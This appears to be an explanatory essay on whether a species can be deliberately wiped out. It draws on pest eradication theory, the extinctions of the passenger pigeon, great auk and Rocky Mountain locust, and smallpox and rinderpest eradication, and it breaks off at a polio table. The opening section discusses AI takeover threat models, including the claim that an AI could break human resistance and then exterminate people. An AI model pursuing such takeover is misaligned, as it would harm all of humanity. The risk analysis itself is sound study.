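# Can a Whole Species Be Wiped Out on Purpose? Evidence from Animals, Diseases and Humans, and What It Means for Extinction Risk from AI

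## What counts as extinction, and what removing a whole species requires

A species is extinct when its last living member dies. People have caused many extinctions, mostly without intending to. Pest controllers and public health agencies have also tried to remove species on purpose for more than a century, with some complete successes and many failures. Their experience is relevant to whether artificial intelligence (AI) could kill every human being, or whether any attack would leave survivors.

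Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, proposed a study of whether AI could cause human extinction and described it for Scientific American in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). His team began with the sceptical hypothesis that humans are "too adaptable, too plentiful and too dispersed" for AI to wipe out with any tool it might have. They concluded that wiping out humanity would be very hard, but not impossible.

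The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on such dangers, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) that the study had used the wrong threshold. It argued that conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want, and that an AI would need only to break human resistance. Once in control, the AI could cause extinction by any means and over any span of time. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expect the fight for control to be hopelessly one-sided. Their 2025 book compares humanity facing a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at almost every intellectual task, to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. Kraus (2025), in a review of the book titled *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, objects that intelligence is not the same as power, and that the obstacles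 the AI faces in the book's takeover story are also chances to stop it.

Vermeer accepts that a great many people could die but doubts that everyone could, so it matters a good deal whether "extinction" means the death of everyone or of nearly everyone.

### What the words mean

Soares speaks of "literally everyone on the planet dying" in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, a CNN story from September 2026. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define extinction just as strictly, as no living member of *Homo sapiens* remaining. An event that kills billions but leaves survivors is a catastrophe rather than an extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki also distinguish extinction from the loss of the ability to reproduce. A last group of people too old to have children is still alive, and concluding that it is certain to die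 out requires further assumptions about biology and the technology it has left.

Other writers define extinction more loosely. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, treat the killing of "all or almost all humans" as a single category. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest, counted fewer than 5,000 survivors as extinction, according to *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* on AISafety.info, a volunteer-run reference site. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* requires every human to be dead, but allows up to 300 years after the takeover. When AI researchers give a probability of "doom", some mean extinction and others mean the collapse of civilisation or the loss of control over society, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Out of 8.3 billion people, an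 event that killed 99% would leave 83 million survivors, while 5,000 survivors would be about one person in 1.7 million.

The International Union for Conservation of Nature, which keeps the Red List of threatened species, counts a species as Extinct only when there is "no reasonable doubt that the last individual has died" (IUCN 2001). Establishing this takes exhaustive surveys across the species' historic range. A species that survives only in captivity, in cultivation or far outside its old range is Extinct in the Wild. IPBES's *extinction*, a glossary entry from the intergovernmental body on biodiversity, also covers local and regional extinction, in which a species disappears from one place, country or continent but survives elsewhere. Regional loss is reversible as long as animals can return on their own or be carried back.

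Eradication is the deliberate removal of a species from a stated area. In *Eradication of Australia's Vertebrate Pests* (1995), Mary Bomford and Peter O'Brien, two Australian government scientists, use the word only for a campaign that permanently removes every wild population from the area by a fixed date. They insist on the date because a campaign without one is just ongoing pest control. The area may be an island, a continent or the world, so an agency can eradicate rats from an island while they remain common elsewhere.

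Disease specialists have argued over the same point. Dowdle reports in *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication* that an expert meeting, the Dahlem Workshop, ranked five outcomes from control up to extinction. According to the Carter Center, an American charity, eradication on this scale means that deliberate efforts have permanently reduced infections to zero worldwide, and extinction means that the agent no longer exists in nature or in any laboratory. A virus that survives only in freezers has therefore been eradicated but is not extinct. About a year after the workshop, another group, whose definitions the CDC (the US public health agency) published, tied eradication to a "defined geographical area", although the workshop had suggested that "regional eradication" was a contradiction in terms.

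### Why small populations die out by themselves

An attacker may not have to kill the last animal. Below some size a population can disappear without further help, and one reason is plain chance in births and deaths. Take a textbook model in which each animal gives birth at rate b and dies at rate d, with b the larger. Let q be the chance that one animal's line eventually dies out. The next event in its life is either its death, with probability d/(b+d), or a birth, with probability b/(b+d), after which two lines must both fail. So

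q = d/(b+d) + [b/(b+d)] q²

and the solution below 1 is q = d/b. For n animals with independent fates, the chance that all the lines fail is (d/b)ⁿ. If deaths run at 80% of births, a single founder's line fails 80% of the time, ten animals fail about 11% of the time, and fifty fail about once in 70,000. The population grows on average in every one of these cases. The small ones are just more exposed to a run of bad luck.

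The model leaves out most of the dangers real animals face. It ignores sex, for instance, but if only five young survive, there is a one in sixteen chance that all five are the same sex. It also treats deaths as independent, although a drought or a hard winter affects every animal in the area at once. A few such years in a row can wipe out a population that would be safe according to the formula. The model also omits inbreeding. In a small group, relatives mate, and their offspring are more likely to inherit two copies of harmful genes that usually have little effect in a single copy. Fewer young then survive, and the group shrinks further.

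Many populations resist this decline because each survivor has more food and space when numbers fall, so breeding and survival improve. In the Allee effect, survival or breeding success instead falls as the population becomes sparse. The behavioural biologist Warder Allee first studied it in the 1930s. *The Allure of the Few*, Brook's (2008) review of a book on the subject by Franck Courchamp, Luděk Berec and Joanna Gascoigne, lists several causes. Scattered animals fail to find mates. Herds become too small to guard against predators. Some male birds display in groups to attract females, and a group that is too small attracts none. A mild Allee effect only slows recovery, but with a strong one, deaths exceed births below a certain density, and the population declines to zero even without further killing.

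The book describes Allee effects as nearly universal. Brook finds its case engaging but thinks the weakest part is its account of how to detect the effect in field data. Most models in wildlife management have left the effect out because managers had no information about its size. The strong form is therefore a real mechanism, but a planner cannot count on it in any given species.

Conservation biologists combine these hazards into one number, the minimum viable population, which is the smallest population with a stated chance of surviving for a stated time. In the simple model above, with deaths at 80% of births, 14 animals are enough for a 95% chance of surviving indefinitely and 21 for a 99% chance. If deaths rise to 95% of births, a 99% chance requires 90 animals. Bad years, inbreeding and a lack of mates would raise all of these numbers, in some species by a great deal. A population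 below its minimum can still survive, but its chances are lower. Bomford and O'Brien note that the minimum is unknown for most pests and that a single fertile pair may sometimes be enough for a recovery. For humans, Vermeer speaks of a few thousand people.

### The conditions for eradication

Bomford and O'Brien drew on campaigns against goats and coypus (large South American rodents) and on attempts to eradicate human diseases. They arrived at six conditions:

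1. Removal outpaces reproduction at every population density.
2. No animals arrive from outside.
3. Every animal that can breed is at risk.
4. The campaigners can detect animals at low density.
5. The benefits of eradication, discounted over time, exceed those of continuing control.
6. Politics and public opinion allow it.

A campaign that fails to meet any of the top three conditions will fail. The rest determine whether eradication is preferable to ordinary control. Landcare Research, a New Zealand institute, uses a seven-rule version and also treats three rules as critical. Vermeer's three adjectives fit this scheme rather well. The condition on removal is harder to meet when a species is plentiful and adaptable, and it is hard to put every individual at risk when the species is dispersed.

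### The removal condition

The demand that removal outpace reproduction has a simple mathematical form. Suppose a population of N animals grows by a fraction r each year, to N(1+r), and hunters then remove a fraction h of what is there. The number left is N(1+r)(1−h). The population shrinks only if

(1+r)(1−h) < 1, which is the same as h > r/(1+r).

Bomford and O'Brien report that culled populations in Australia and elsewhere grow by 86% a year for feral pigs and 20% for feral horses. A yearly cull of 46% (0.86 divided by 1.86) would therefore keep pig numbers steady, while horses would need a cull of just under 17%. A cull between those two rates would shrink a horse population but let a pig population keep growing.

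| Share removed each year | Pigs (r = 0.86) | Horses (r = 0.20) |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | grow 58% a year | grow 2% a year |
| 40% | grow 12% a year | shrink 28% a year, below one animal in year 29 |
| 60% | shrink 26% a year, below one animal in year 32 | shrink 52% a year, below one animal in year 13 |

Even in the rows where eradication succeeds, it takes a long time, and the calculation assumes that hunters keep killing the same percentage to the end. If they killed 99% of the 10,000 pigs in one season and then stopped, the remaining 100 would be back to 10,000 in under eight years at the same growth rate. Horses would take about 25 years. This is why the New Zealand ecologist John Parkes, whom Bomford and O'Brien quote, warned that "an operation that kills 99% of the population is a failure" if eradication is the aim.

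The condition is hard to meet mainly because it must hold at every density, and both r and h change as density falls. Survivors of a cull eat better and breed faster. On Raoul Island in New Zealand, where removing the goats took 12 years, the remaining goats doubled their birth rate, and Bomford and O'Brien say that hunters then had to take twice the proportion to keep numbers falling. In a hypothetical population where births add 50% a year and natural deaths take 20%, hunters must remove more than 23% a year to reduce numbers. Doubling the births raises that threshold to 44%.

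Meanwhile h, the share removed each year, tends to fall as animals become scarce. In northern Australia, the cost of shooting one more feral buffalo from a helicopter rose steeply as the population shrank. A team hunting pigs might remove 60% a year while pigs are everywhere, but a smaller share as their numbers drop. Once that share falls to 46%, the decline stops, and the team then kills each year exactly as many pigs as the herd adds. The ecologist Graeme Caughley wrote in 1977 that most attempts at elimination had ended this way, as "unplanned and undesired exercises in sustained yield harvesting".

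The Allee effect works in the other direction. If r drops below zero at low density, (1+r) is less than 1 and the population shrinks even with no removal. The outcome depends on whether hunters become unable to reach the remaining animals before the animals become too sparse to breed fast enough to replace themselves. Money can also affect the outcome. Brook describes an economic Allee effect in which collectors and poachers pay more for a species as it becomes rarer, so hunting intensifies just when interest in an ordinary pest campaign would be fading.

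### Newcomers, hold-outs and the last few

Even a cull that satisfies the formula fails if animals keep arriving from outside. If ten horses wander in each year after a 40% cull, the herd settles at about 36 animals. A Scottish campaign against an isolated population of fewer than 5,000 muskrats succeeded, while campaigns in continental Europe, where muskrats were widespread, failed. California has declared the oriental fruit fly eradicated 15 times, but it has kept reappearing.

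Putting every breeding animal at risk means that each must be catchable by some method at some time, though not all at once. If 1% of the pigs never enter traps, catching all the others leaves the same 100 founders as before, and their descendants will also be wary if wariness is heritable. Eradication campaigns therefore combine methods, so that an animal that avoids one may be caught by another.

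Failing to find survivors is weak evidence that there are none. Landcare Research's *Start and stop rules in pest eradication* describes the choice managers face after dropping poison from the air. They can search the whole area at great expense, or, as most do, wait until any survivors have bred enough to be obvious and then start again.

Cost and public opposition have stopped eradication campaigns that were otherwise feasible. Eradication is expensive at the start and repays the money over decades. In a hypothetical case from Bomford and O'Brien, it pays for itself within 30 years if future benefits count in full, but not if they are discounted by 10% a year. When the US Navy tried to shoot the goats on San Clemente Island, off California, the group Give Our Animals Time sued, and the Navy had to switch to non-lethal methods, which failed. These limits apply to public agencies, which have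 budgets and answer to voters. An attacker that answered to nobody would not face them, but it would still have to remove individuals faster than they were replaced and reach every one that could breed.

Bomford and O'Brien judged that goats and rabbits on the Australian mainland failed the test. In 1995 they knew of no well-established introduced vertebrate that anyone had eradicated from any continent. Their pessimism about large areas is now somewhat out of date. PestSmart's *Eradications of vertebrate pests in Australia* (2020) counts at least 1,300 eradication attempts on islands worldwide and describes a move to increasingly large islands, and even to continents.

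## Passenger pigeons, great auks and Rocky Mountain locusts: abundant animals lost without a plan

North Americans wiped out two of their continent's most abundant animals without trying to. The passenger pigeon, a bird of the eastern forests, had numbered in the billions, and the Rocky Mountain locust, a swarming grasshopper of the West, in the trillions. Both had vanished from the wild by the early 1900s. The great auk, a flightless seabird of the North Atlantic, had died out about fifty years earlier. People hunted the two birds for profit, and farmers would gladly have been rid of the locust, but nobody set out to exterminate any of the three species.

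### The passenger pigeon

The naturalist John James Audubon described a mile-wide flock of passenger pigeons that blocked out the sun and took three days to pass overhead. *Drastic population fluctuations explain the rapid extinction of the passenger pigeon* (Hung, Shaner and colleagues, 2014) uses the usual estimate of 3 to 5 billion birds for the early and middle 1800s. The pigeons nested in vast colonies, moving each year to wherever the beeches and oaks had dropped the most nuts.

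Native Americans and settlers had long eaten passenger pigeons. Around the middle of the nineteenth century, dealers began selling pigeon meat, and live birds for shooting matches, on a much larger scale. Professional hunters learned by telegraph where a flock had settled and sent the birds to market by rail, as an archaeologist recounts in The Conversation. Several states passed protective laws in the 1870s and 1880s, but hunters largely ignored them. The species had probably disappeared from the wild by 1900, and nobody claimed the rewards offered in the years around 1911 for evidence of a wild pigeon. Martha, the last captive bird, died at the Cincinnati Zoo on 1 September 1914.

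Audubon had thought hunting could never do this, because he believed the birds at least doubled their numbers every year and "nothing but the gradual diminution of our forests" could reduce them. The Natural History Museum in London also says that habitat loss probably had the largest effect, since settlers had destroyed almost half of the native forest in the United States by the late 1800s. One version of this theory is that the pigeons starved for lack of nuts. The archaeologist and several colleagues tested it by measuring isotopes in pigeon bones, which record what an animal ate over months or years. They sampled 90 birds from Ontario and Quebec, according to SFU, the Canadian university where two of them worked. Most had lived on nuts, but some had eaten mostly corn, and the corn-eaters included young and old birds from every genetic group. Pigeons could evidently feed on farms as the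 forest shrank, although they still needed trees to nest in.

Stanton (2014), in *Present-day risk assessment would have predicted the extinction of the passenger pigeon*, used 6,000 population models covering 1800 to 1900 to compare the causes of the extinction. The models differed in how fast the birds bred, how much their numbers fluctuated, how often a nesting colony failed and whether the forest shrank. Some included commercial hunting from 1845, with a maximum kill of between 2 and 10 million birds a year. Stanton ran each model 1,000 times and counted the species as effectively extinct if it fell to 1,000 females.

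Forest clearance reduced the pigeons' numbers more than hunting did, but it rarely wiped them out. Only 467 of the 6,000 models reached the threshold in any run, and all 467 included commercial hunting. In those models, the size of the hunt influenced the risk of collapse most (35%), followed by the birds' growth rate (27%), the frequency of nest failures (25%) and, last, habitat loss (about 1%). This makes sense because half the forest could still support about half of the several billion pigeons.

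Even in the models with a commercial harvest, the average chance of collapse was about 1%. Ten million birds are a third of 1% of three billion. The worst cases combined heavy hunting with slow breeding, wide swings in numbers and frequent nest failures. They also needed a peak kill above 4 million birds a year, which is at the high end of contemporary estimates. So either hunters did kill that many or something else helped cause the extinction.

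The pigeons' dependence on large flocks is an obvious candidate. Predators at a huge colony could eat only a small share of the young, and many birds searching together were more likely to find a good crop of nuts. A small flock would lose both advantages, which could amount to a strong Allee effect. *Novel evolutionary dynamics of small populations in breast cancer adjuvant and neoadjuvant therapy* (Artzy-Randrup, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) uses the pigeon as a model for treating tumours in two stages. In its account, hunting and forest clearance shrank the flocks in the first stage, and the small flocks then failed in the second.

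There is little direct evidence for this Allee effect. Captive pigeons often tried to breed and rarely raised healthy young, but Stanton suggests poor food may have been the reason. Small colonies and single pairs also nested away from the main colony fairly often, which would be odd if the birds could breed only in large groups. Stanton left the effect out of the models because nobody had the data to estimate it.

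### What the pigeon's genes can and cannot settle

Hung and colleagues proposed that natural causes, as well as hunting, contributed to the passenger pigeon's extinction. They sequenced DNA from the toe pads of museum specimens and used three of the genomes to estimate the effective population size, meaning the size of an idealised steady population with the same genetic diversity. Their estimate was about 330,000, or one ten-thousandth of the 19th-century count. In most animals the ratio is nearer one in ten.

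Population crashes could explain the gap. Over many generations, the effective size is roughly the harmonic mean of the actual sizes:

1/Nₑ = average of 1/N

The low points dominate this kind of average. A population of 3 billion for nine generations and 1 million for the tenth would have an effective size of only about 10 million. Hung and colleagues therefore concluded that the pigeon population, like that of a locust, had repeatedly boomed and crashed. They estimated that acorns alone could have fed 7 or 8 billion birds in a good year but only 60 to 170 million in a bad one. They hypothesized that commercial hunting coincided with a natural downswing and prevented the usual recovery. They concede that changes in food and climate do not account for the whole gap.

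The estimate of 300,000 passenger pigeons is an effective population size, which is not an ordinary average. Discover Wildlife's *It once numbered in the millions and even blocked out the sun* misreads it when it objects that a species with a recorded colony of over 100 million birds could hardly have averaged 300,000 in untouched forest. Murray, Soares and colleagues (2017) raise a better objection in *Natural selection shaped the rise and fall of passenger pigeon genomic diversity*, where they argue that low genetic diversity in this species is weak evidence of its past numbers.

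Murray and colleagues attribute the passenger pigeon's low genetic diversity to natural selection, which works more efficiently in a very large population. When a useful mutation spreads or a harmful one disappears, neighbouring DNA on the chromosome spreads or disappears with it, which reduces diversity there too. The affected stretch is longer where chromosomes rarely swap segments, which in birds means the middle of the large chromosomes. The researchers compared four passenger pigeon genomes with two from the band-tailed pigeon, a close living relative. The passenger pigeons had low diversity in those middle regions and higher diversity towards the ends, while the band-tailed pigeons barely showed the pattern. A population crash should reduce diversity across the whole genome, so selection is the better explanation for the uneven pattern.

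Murray and colleagues also analysed mitochondrial DNA, which animals inherit only from their mothers, from 41 passenger pigeons. They estimated an effective population size of 13 million (range 2 to 58 million) that had been stable for 20,000 years. Norwegian SciTech News (2018) attributes the conflict with the earlier result partly to this different starting point. A curve covering 20,000 years would not show a few bad acorn seasons, so the pigeon's numbers may still have swung from year to year. But the genetic evidence that a natural crash contributed to the extinction is now weak. Commercial hunting and the disturbance it caused at the nests remain the best-supported cause, and the loss of the large flocks plausibly explains why the last birds failed to recover.

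### The great auk

The great auk may also have numbered in the millions. It bred on islands from Newfoundland to Scotland, could not fly, and laid one egg a year, which it did not replace if someone took it. European crews began killing auks in large numbers around 1500, and feather hunters joined them in the late 1700s. In June 1844, hunters on Eldey, an island off Iceland, killed the last reliably recorded breeding pair for a museum collection.

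Thomas, Carvalho and colleagues (2019), in *Demographic reconstruction from ancient DNA supports rapid extinction of the great auk*, asked whether the species was already in trouble before 1500. They extracted DNA from 66 bones, got usable results from 35, and added six published sequences, for a total of 41 complete mitochondrial genomes between about 170 and 15,000 years old. A species in long decline usually loses genetic variety and splits into isolated groups, but they found neither pattern in the great auk. Only two of the 41 sequences were identical, the later birds were as varied as the earlier ones, and the data fitted a constant population size.

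The team acknowledges that this test can detect little. A rapid population decline in a long-lived bird leaves almost no genetic trace, so the DNA cannot show whether the final decline began before or after intensive hunting. Auk bones found in Britain and Scandinavia suggest a regional decline over the past 2,000 years, which the DNA did not show either. The sample was also small, and mitochondrial DNA counts as a single genetic marker.

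They therefore asked separately whether hunting could have been enough. They used the simulation program Vortex, starting with 2 million or 6 million birds, including young, and removing a fixed number every year for 350 years. Their assumptions favoured survival. Every mature bird bred successfully each year, natural death rates were the lowest known for any member of the auk family, and inbreeding did no harm. Some runs also halved the death rate as the birds became scarce, to allow for reduced competition.

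| Birds killed each year, as a share of the starting population | Share of eggs taken | Death rate falls as birds become scarce | Extinct within 350 years, from 2 million | Extinct within 350 years, from 6 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 5% | no | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 5% | no | 79% | 86% |
| 10% | 5% | yes | 22% | 33% |
| 10.5% | none | yes | 19% | 15% |
| 10.5% | 5% | yes | 100% | 100% |

The change from safety to certain extinction is abrupt because the number killed each year stays the same while the population shrinks. A yearly kill of 210,000 is 10.5% of 2 million birds but 21% of 1 million, so once deaths exceed births, hunters kill a larger share of the remaining birds every year.

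It seems hunters could easily have made a kill of that size. Fleets of 300 to 400 ships visited the Newfoundland fishing grounds each year, and according to one report two vessels killed about 1,000 auks in half an hour off Funk Island. At that rate, 400 ships hunting for half an hour a year would have killed 200,000. Killing even 40,000 birds a year carried a 19% to 33% risk of extinction if auks had the same death rates as razorbills, their closest living relatives. This probably overstates the risk, because razorbills can replace a lost egg and so can withstand higher losses. Thomas and colleagues conclude that hunting alone was very probably enough to cause the extinction, but not that it was the only cause.

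The weakness of the calculation is that it assumes a fixed kill. A catch of 210,000 auks a year is plausible when there were millions of them, but much less so when there were 300,000. The real catch would have fallen as the birds became scarce, so something else would have to explain the loss of the last ones.

### The Rocky Mountain locust

The Rocky Mountain locust was far more numerous than either bird, though the published figures are unreliable. Kris Yotam's wiki's *Rocky Mountain locust* describes a single swarm of 12.5 trillion insects weighing 27.5 million tons. Times Higher Education gives 15 trillion insects for the swarms at their height, but only 8.5 million tons. At least one of those weights must be badly wrong. After swarms stripped the Great Plains between 1874 and 1877, Congress set up the United States Entomological Commission to study and control them, according to the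 review *Control of Pest Grasshoppers in North America*. Within about 25 years the locust was gone. The last live specimen dates from 1902, according to the Mississippi Entomological Museum's *Rocky Mountain Locust* (2021).

Jeffrey Lockwood of the University of Wyoming and his colleague DeBrey published the leading explanation in 1990. Locusts are grasshoppers with two adult forms. In some years they crowd together and swarm across a continent, and between outbreaks they live singly and in far smaller numbers. Lockwood and DeBrey argued that in those quiet years the Rocky Mountain locust bred mainly along river valleys in Montana and Idaho. Late in the 19th century, settlers took over the same valleys for cattle and crops.

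The locust was vulnerable in the valleys because of how it bred. Females laid their eggs just below the surface of the soil in late summer and early autumn, and the eggs remained there until spring. The young then had no wings for six to eight weeks, according to Animal Diversity Web's *Melanoplus spretus*. Cattle, ploughs and irrigation water could therefore destroy a whole generation before it could fly. The valleys had been the locust's refuge from drought and hunger on the plains, and farmers happened to want the same land.

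This would explain why trillions of insects did not protect the species, since the swarms were temporary and its survival depended on a much smaller population in a much smaller area. It would also explain why nobody noticed a cause at the time, since farmers would have been ploughing up the eggs of an insect that was no longer bothering them. But the evidence is circumstantial. Few people had collected specimens of such a common pest, and researchers now recover bodies from glaciers. The argument also requires that no breeding population survived in a valley the farmers had left alone, which is hard to establish now. *Insights into the neutral and adaptive processes shaping the spatial distribution*, a genetic study of the Moroccan locust, still describes the extinction as inexplicable. Hung and colleagues suggest that the locust, like the pigeon in their account, fell to a natural low and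 could not recover. That is compatible with the farming hypothesis, and it fits the locust, which is known to boom and crash, better than it fits the pigeon.

### Why hunters might stop, and why they might not

Farmers could destroy the last locusts without looking for them. Hunters have to find their prey, and economists have a standard argument that they will give up before the species is gone. Courchamp, Angulo and colleagues (2006), in *Rarity Value and Species Extinction*, set it out using the Gordon-Schaefer model, which describes hunting or fishing that nobody regulates. Let x be the number of animals and E the amount of hunting. Then

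dx/dt = rx(1 − x/K) − qEx

dE/dt = αE(pqx − c)

The first line gives the animals' natural growth, at rate r up to the number K that the habitat can support, minus the catch, which depends on how easy the animals are to take (q). In the second line, hunting increases when it makes a profit and decreases when it makes a loss. The price of one animal is p, the cost of a unit of hunting is c, and α is how quickly hunters respond.

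Killing one animal costs c/(qx), which rises without limit as the population x approaches zero. At a fixed price p, hunters break even when x = c/(pq). Below that number they lose money and leave, and the population recovers unless it is already so small that it dies out on its own.

Courchamp and colleagues changed one assumption by letting the price rise as the animal becomes rarer. Suppose a day's hunting costs $100 and a hunter catches one animal a day when 1,000 are left, two when 2,000 are left, and so on. Suppose also an ordinary buyer pays $20, but collectors push the price up to $20 + 80,000,000/x², where x is the number of animals left.

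| Animals left | Cost of killing one | Profit at a fixed price of $20 | Price with rarity value | Profit with rarity value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $10 | $10 | $21 | $11 |
| 4,000 | $25 | −$5 | $25 | $0 |
| 2,000 | $50 | −$30 | $40 | −$10 |
| 1,000 | $100 | −$80 | $100 | $0 |
| 500 | $200 | −$180 | $340 | $140 |
| 100 | $1,000 | −$980 | $8,020 | $7,020 |

With the fixed price, hunting stops being profitable when the population falls to 5,000. With rarity value, hunting breaks even at both 4,000 and 1,000. The population can settle at 4,000, because hunters lose money if they push it a little lower. But if disease, a hard winter or a burst of overhunting takes it below 1,000, hunting becomes profitable again, and every kill raises the price of the next animal. Courchamp and colleagues call this the anthropogenic Allee effect, and Brook's review describes it in collectors and poachers.

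Their examples show that rarity does raise prices. Collectors in Papua New Guinea paid more for rarer butterflies of the same size, and trophy hunters paid more for rarer wild sheep and goats, with auction bids above $400,000 for the right to shoot one. In California the white abalone, a shellfish eaten as a delicacy, declined by more than 99.99% while its price rose sharply. In the 1990s, 100 to 200 boats were still looking for the Chinese bahaba, a fish whose swim bladder is used in traditional medicine, even though crews caught fewer than six a year. Official protection can also add to demand. Of 89 species with some record of illegal trade that moved to the strictest list of the international wildlife trade treaty, 23 saw illegal trade peak around the time of the change.

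The model requires the price to rise and to stay above the cost of the search, down to the last animal. Courchamp and colleagues admit that the second condition is harder to test and that their price data show correlation rather than cause. The bahaba boats come closest to satisfying both conditions. Of the three lost species, only the great auk fits the model. Once food and feather hunters had made it rare, museums and private collectors competed for its skins and eggs, which explains why people still pursued the last few.

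Passenger pigeons were killed for cheap meat, so their slaughter can be explained without such a premium. They still gathered in colonies as their numbers fell, and the telegraph made the colonies easy to locate, whereas the standard model treats scarce animals as scattered and therefore expensive to find. Auks came back to the same few islands every summer, and some died on fishing lines and in nets set for other catches. For animals like these, the cost of one more kill stays low until very late in the decline, so ordinary hunting can reduce them much further than the model predicts.

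## Smallpox and rinderpest: the two viruses eradicated on purpose

Smallpox and rinderpest disappeared from nature because governments set out to remove them, whereas nobody planned the loss of the pigeon, the auk or the locust. No other deliberate worldwide eradication has succeeded. The severe form of smallpox killed about three in ten of the people it infected. Rinderpest, or cattle plague, could wipe out a family's herd in a few days. Both viruses survived longest in East Africa, in communities that doctors and vets had trouble reaching.

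### Smallpox

In 1966 the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) voted special funds for an intensified programme to eradicate smallpox. It began on 1 January 1967 with a target of ten years. Smallpox was then spreading in 31 countries and territories, home to more than a billion people, and infected 10 to 15 million of them a year. Governments reported only 131,776 cases in 1967, so roughly 99 in every 100 went unreported.

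The first plan was to vaccinate more than 80% of the population in each of these countries. Suppose one patient would infect R other people if nobody were immune, and vaccination prevents a share h of those infections. The outbreak shrinks if

R(1−h) < 1, which is the same as h > 1 − 1/R.

This is the same condition the pig hunters faced, with R in place of 1+r. If each smallpox patient infects about five others, which is within the usual estimates, the threshold is 80%. But a campaign that vaccinated 80% of a billion people would leave 200 million unprotected. Unvaccinated people tended to live near each other, in places vaccinators seldom visited, so the virus could keep circulating among them.

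The American epidemiologist William Foege developed a more selective method, described in Ohio State University's history magazine Origins. Teams searched for remaining cases and vaccinated each patient's contacts, so that immune people surrounded each case. The formula still applies, but h is now the share of a patient's likely victims whom the team protects in time. If that share is 90%, R falls from 5 to 0.5, even in a country where most people are unvaccinated. At that rate, 10,000 cases fall to less than one in 14 rounds of infection, which for smallpox takes well under a year.

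Ring vaccination suited smallpox unusually well. Nearly everyone who caught it developed a rash that any villager could recognise. Patients spread the virus mainly after falling ill, and the vaccine could still protect people who received it within a few days of exposure. The teams also had a cheap two-pronged needle that used less vaccine than older tools. A novice could learn to use it in fifteen minutes, according to EBSCO's *World Health Organization Intensifies Its Campaign to Eradicate Smallpox*. The same article reports that the 80% vaccination target turned out to be unnecessary.

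By September 1973 only Bangladesh, Ethiopia, India, Nepal and Pakistan still had continuous smallpox transmission, and the programme concentrated its searches there. Some governments made this harder by hiding outbreaks, including Iran and Iraq in the early 1970s and Somalia in 1976, after the virus had come back across its border. The last natural case was Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in the Somali port of Merca, who fell ill in October 1977, almost ten months after the target date, and recovered.

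WHO then had to establish that no cases remained. Independent experts visited each formerly infected country and chose for themselves which areas to inspect. They wanted two years without a case, and evidence that the local reporting system would have detected one. In two years, a surviving chain of smallpox would have had to pass unnoticed through about 40 successive patients with conspicuous rashes, so the absence of reports was much stronger evidence than a lack of sightings is for rats on an island. A global commission certified the eradication in December 1979, and the World Health Assembly declared it in May 1980.

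The smallpox programme cost about $23 million a year from 1967 to 1979, according to the Center for Global Development, an American think tank. Donors paid $98 million in total and the affected countries paid $200 million. The United States no longer has to vaccinate against smallpox or treat it, which saves it the equivalent of its whole contribution every 26 days.

### Rinderpest

Vets already had a good rinderpest vaccine, developed in Kenya, but it needed refrigeration. In the final stages of eradication, the virus survived in the herding country of the Greater Horn of Africa, which *Rinderpest Eradication* (Mariner, House and colleagues, 2012) describes as having weak governance, poor security and little infrastructure. In 1990 Jeffrey Mariner, then a vet at Tufts University, produced a version of the vaccine that could go without refrigeration until use. According to *Why technical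 breakthroughs matter*, from the International Livestock Research Institute, vets and technicians could now carry it in backpacks into war zones where veterinary services had collapsed.

The remaining problem was finding the infected herds, which moved constantly. Nomadic herders recognized the disease by sight and knew whose cattle had it, so they advised the scientists on which animals to vaccinate and when. The campaign also trained local people as animal health workers, who reached herds that earlier campaigns had missed and then watched for new illness, as Tufts Now's *15 Years After the Eradication of Rinderpest, Lessons Still Ring True* (2026) recounts. Mariner has said the campaign might not have succeeded without this system.

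One of these workers, Tom Olaka, reported the last outbreak in 2000, in the borderlands of Uganda, Sudan and Kenya, according to ILRI's *Rinderpest*. Other accounts date the last confirmed infection to 2001, in wild buffalo in Kenya. Vets kept looking for cases for another decade. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization declared the world free of rinderpest on 28 June 2011, a month after the World Organisation for Animal Health did.

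### The stocks in laboratories

Both viruses still exist. Two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, hold the official stocks of smallpox virus, and WHO's member states have repeatedly put off a decision to destroy them. The 2011 resolution on rinderpest asked governments to keep samples of the virus under safe laboratory conditions, according to Tufts Now's *Tufts researchers instrumental in developing vaccine that wiped out cattle plague* (2011).

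Smallpox and rinderpest are therefore eradicated but not extinct, although people often call them extinct. The difference matters because virus kept in laboratories can escape. In 1978, less than a year after Maalin fell ill, smallpox from a university laboratory in Birmingham, England, infected a medical photographer, who died.

### Why these two diseases

Smallpox and rinderpest shared several biological weaknesses. The most important was that neither had a reservoir host, a second species in which a disease keeps circulating after it has become rare in the first. Smallpox infected only humans. Rinderpest also infected buffalo, wildebeest and other wild animals, but it died out among them once vaccination had removed it from nearby cattle.

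Lasting immunity mattered because vaccination protected a person for years, usually long enough for the campaign to finish. If immunity had worn off within months, the teams would have had to revaccinate the same villages indefinitely. Polio and Guinea worm, whose cases have been kept close to zero for years, each lack at least one of these weaknesses.

| | Smallpox | Rinderpest | Wild polio | Guinea worm |
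|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reservoir host | None | None | None | Dogs and some other animals |
| Visible illness | Rash in nearly every case | Usually severe, but mild in some herds | Paralysis in about 1 infection in 200 | A worm breaks through the skin about a year after infection |
| Vaccine | Yes | Yes | Yes, in several doses | None |
| Immunity after infection | Lasting | Lifelong | Lasting, but only to the same type | None |

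### Polio

Polio had three wild types. WHO declared type 2 eradicated in 2015 and type 3 in 2019, and type 1 now persists only in Afghanistan and Pakistan. The mid-August edition of WHO's *Polio Global update* (2026) shows how unsteady the last stage has been:

| Year | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wild polio cases worldwide | 33 | 176 | 140 | 6 | 30 | 12 | 99 | 52 |

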